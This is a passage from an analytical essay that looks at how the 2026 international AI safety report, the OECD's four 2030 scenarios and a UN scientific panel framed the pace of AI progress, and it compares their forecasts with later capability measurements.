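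Their argument separates steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they redesigned whole factories around many small motors, which took about forty years. Safety rules and the harm that mistakes can cause slow adoption further in fields such as medicine.

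Most of this concerns how fast AI changes the world rather than how fast the models improve, so someone could accept that capabilities are advancing extremely rapidly and still expect their effects to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor also have doubts about capabilities. They think benchmarks are weak evidence of practical usefulness, and they doubt that AI will greatly outperform well-equipped people at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion.

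Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project described the other extreme in *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland was an informal reviewer of the 2026 Report, so the writing team had access to views from both ends of the debate.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He argued that AI was spreading unusually fast because doctors, lawyers and other professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that having access to a tool is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used one on a typical day.

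In November 2025 people from both sides published a list of points they agreed on. They expected AI to remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do almost everything people can, and they agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, while perhaps still failing at everyday tasks. The list is more informative than the three-way formula because it includes both sides' shared expectations and shows that they disagree mainly about how soon a system that can do almost everything people can will arrive.

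The 2026 Report said that experts disagreed about whether the gap between AI capability and deployment would close quickly, and it did not resolve the disagreement. It reported that coding assistants had become widespread among programmers within one to four years, while medical systems that matched doctors' diagnoses in research often needed another three to five years to reach widespread use. At least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, but small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lacked the expertise and money to adopt AI.

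Later evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that constraints inside firms slow AI's effects. Chen and Stratton found that AI raised programmers' output by more than it raised their firms' output, because colleagues still had to review the code. This finding is weaker support for the claim that these effects will take decades, since firms can change how they review code much faster than they can rebuild factories.

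### The OECD's four scenarios

The largest change in the 2026 Report was a set of four scenarios from Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD, each describing the most capable systems of 2030.

In the **Progress Stalls** scenario, AI systems closely resemble those of 2025. They can quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they still make up facts, lose track of long tasks and need detailed instructions. Progress could stall if larger training runs and more reasoning training stopped producing gains, or if investors withdrew. The historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

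**Progress Slows** describes useful assistants that can use a computer, search the web and, to a limited extent, deal with other people for a user. They handle tasks that would take a person hours or days, if someone defines the task clearly and reviews the important decisions. Robots mostly stay in controlled places such as laboratories and warehouses. The discovery of antibiotics slowed in a similar way. Researchers found many from the 1940s to the 1960s, then fewer once they had found the easy ones.

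In the **Progress Continues** scenario, AI is more like an expert collaborator. With only high-level direction, it can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month at a computer, and it learns on the job to some extent. The scenario is compared to Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years for five decades.

In the **Progress Accelerates** scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work and can revise their own plans when circumstances change. Robots still mostly lag behind people unless developers have built them for a particular job. The precedent for this scenario is DNA sequencing, where new methods made costs fall faster and faster.

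To build the scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research published up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts and asked an OECD expert group to comment on drafts. They also rated AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every ability. Those scores stay the same in the scenario where progress stalls. In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on everything except the two physical abilities, where it reaches 4.

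They then extended trends in time horizons, using METR's data on several kinds of task. If progress stalls, the horizon stops at twice its 2025 value. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. If progress continues, the horizon doubles at a constant rate, and if progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The figures below are for mid-2030. They use a 50% success rate, except for driving, where the horizon is how long a car goes without human intervention.

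| Task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days | over a month | over a month |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over a month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over a month | over a month |
| Navigating websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | over a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | over a month |
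| Driving | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

These figures make the scenarios much easier to check than words like "slowly" or "rapidly" do, but they are very sensitive to the assumptions. For computer use, the projected 2030 horizon falls from over a month to three hours if each doubling takes 30% longer. Nobody can measure the growth rate precisely enough early on to tell which of these outcomes to expect.

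### Who the OECD asked, and what they expected

The scenarios are not independent of the 2026 Report, which uses them, because seven of the nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed also worked on the report. These were Bengio and six of the report's senior advisers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley. An eighth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which houses part of the report's secretariat. The only other expert was Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University. Hobbs and colleagues chose the experts for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, so the experts were better placed to judge technical progress than investment, regulation or adoption, which are also among the causes in the scenarios.

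The experts' expectations for AI in 2030 matched the "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues" scenarios, but they all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some considered superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even within decades.

Bengio and colleagues left out this clustering in the middle. They wrote that all four scenarios were plausible and that there was "little expert consensus" on which was most likely. Nine people, most of them connected to the report, are too few to produce a reliable probability. But a policymaker could have learned from their answers that experts regarded the two extremes as possibilities to prepare for, and the two middle scenarios as roughly what they expected. Hobbs and colleagues declined to assign probabilities, saying the future was too uncertain, which is a weak reason because people use probabilities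 precisely when they are uncertain.

The 2026 Report also omits eight variants in which abilities advance at unusual relative speeds. In one, AI becomes skilled at solving problems but cannot durably learn after training. In another, it does well at computer tasks but remains poor at physical ones. The four main scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Since then, AI's ability in mathematics has moved far ahead of its ability in office work, so the variants may be a better guide to 2026 than any single rate of progress for AI as a whole.

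### Where 2026 falls among the scenarios

The scenarios end in 2030, but their growth rates also imply values for today, which are simplest to check for software. The software horizon was about two hours in mid-2025 and had been doubling every seven months. The middle column below applies each scenario's rule from July 2025, assuming the first doubling takes seven months.

| Scenario | Implied software horizon, November 2026 | OECD figure for mid-2030 |
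|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | at most 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 8 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 10 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 11 hours | over a month |

By November 2026, AI could reportedly finish software tasks that take a person about 40 hours, more than three times the length implied by the fastest scenario. Part of the difference comes from METR's revision of its test, which raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the fastest scenario's figure by the same amount gives only 17 hours. The latest measurements are too uncertain for the exact multiple to mean much, but AI has clearly passed the level at which software progress was supposed to stall.

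Whether AI has also passed the 2030 level for Progress Slows depends on what "2 days" means. AI has passed two working days, or 16 hours, but the OECD appears to use 24-hour days. Doubling two hours every seven months for five years gives about 760 hours, which is 32 days of 24 hours or 95 working days. The table gives 24 days for Progress Continues, which is closer to 32. If the days have 24 hours, AI was close to the mid-2030 figure for Progress Slows three and a half years early.

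The three scenarios with growth differ by only a few hours in 2026, so even a precise measurement that year could not have shown which of them was coming true. Progress started fast, but no result from 2026 can rule out a later slowdown. Hobbs and colleagues allowed that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

### The numerical forecasts

The 2026 Report relied mainly on the Forecasting Research Institute for forecasts. The figures probably come from the Institute's standing panel of over 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. The Institute also surveys superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

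According to Bengio and colleagues, the experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. GPT-5 had reached about 25% when they wrote. In June 2026, less than a year after the experts' forecast became public, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of the test, above the 2030 figure. Some of the increase came from Epoch AI correcting errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, no model could honestly have scored above 58% on the original version. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise from 25% to 87%.

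Forecasters also expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much later than it came. Both examples come from mathematics, so they are weak evidence about forecasts in other areas, such as law or housework.

The experts also expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, or about 35 GW at the country's 2023 level of generation. AI chips worldwide were already using tens of gigawatts in July 2026, so this forecast looks more likely to be too low than too high. Another prediction, that the deployment of self-driving vehicles will still be "limited" in 2030, will be hard to judge because it includes no number.

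In a pilot study, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

This threefold acceleration may be closer than either group thought. Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, and multiplying that increase by METR's later factor of 1.4 to 1.9 gives roughly 2.7 to 3.6 times the earlier pace. The calculation is crude because it compares recent progress with the two years before April 2024 rather than the whole period since 2018. The faster pace would also have to last for two years. Still, the calculation suggests that 8% was too low.

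The 2026 Report's section on future capabilities shows how far forecasters differed only in its comparison of specialists and superforecasters. For mathematics and electricity, it gives only the median. A median of 75% could come from a panel that agreed almost perfectly or from one split between 50% and 100%, so the spread was worth including in a section about expert disagreement.

### Whether the range was too wide

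The three-way summary accurately reflected how much experts disagreed in May 2024, and the rules required Bengio to present disagreements objectively. But he listed the views without weighing them, which gave policymakers little to act on.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion now and would avoid $10 billion of harm if AI progress triples in speed, but would do nothing otherwise. At the superforecasters' 8% probability, its expected benefit is $0.8 billion, so it isn't worth buying. It is worth buying at the specialists' 20%, which puts the expected benefit at $2 billion. A government told only that acceleration is "plausible" can't tell whether to buy the safeguard.

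Weighing the views would also have caused problems. Any probability from the writing team would have attracted criticism, and a panel nominated by 30 countries might never have agreed on one. Under the rules, the Chair could instead have printed several groups' estimates side by side without endorsing any of them. The 2026 Report does this once, for acceleration.

By then its team also had evidence against one of the three views, that progress would be slow. Bengio and colleagues wrote that developments since January 2025 had been largely consistent with the rapid trajectories in the previous edition. They did not say what this implied for the people who had expected slow progress, or whether those people had changed their minds. None of the editions tracked how the experts' predictions turned out, although a series of reports is well suited to doing so.

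A wide range is easier to defend as a planning tool. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also sorts its five futures by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and treats adoption, effects on jobs, security and cooperation between countries as separate uncertainties. A minister can use scenarios like these to check whether a policy would still work if AI advanced faster than expected, without knowing how likely that is. The OECD scenarios serve this purpose well, but they help much less with deciding how much to spend on each possibility.

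### The recorded objection

Only one member of the government-nominated panel, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, recorded an objection in the Interim Report. He found its general tone "excessively negative". He noted that the report did say the future of AI was not predetermined, but said its language could give the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He thought this might weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

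His criticism was of the whole report, and it does not fit the passages on pace well, because they gave slow progress as much weight as fast progress. Bengio did not answer it directly. He wrote in his closing note that a balanced discussion had been especially important to him, and the conclusion repeated that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". The executive summary of the 2026 Report mentions benefits in healthcare, research and education early on, though it is still mainly about risk.

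Seoighe also asked for more on how generative AI affects information, education and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The 2026 Report moved partly in the opposite direction by narrowing its scope to risks at the frontier of AI.

No panel member recorded an objection to the three-way formula. That may be because it was fair, but it also included every possible view, so nobody had a reason to object.

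### How the UN panel framed the question

The *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel that Bengio co-chairs. One of its seven subjects is the science of AI and its likely trajectories, and another is human rights, information and democracy. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

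This approach avoids much of the difficulty with the earlier formula, because a government can judge whether safeguards are falling behind without knowing whether AI will match human workers in 2030 or in 2045. The warning could hold in any scenario where capabilities keep growing, even slowly, while better safeguards or a plateau in capabilities would count against it. But the warning is also less specific about AI itself, and a government planning for jobs or electricity still needs some idea of how fast AI will progress.

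The two bodies also describe the problem of when to act slightly differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The 2026 Report made the same point but gave equal weight to the opposite danger, that governments which act too early may lock in measures that don't work. How to balance those dangers depends heavily on how fast AI is advancing. The panel plans to publish briefs on fast-moving subjects between its annual reports, the next of which is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.
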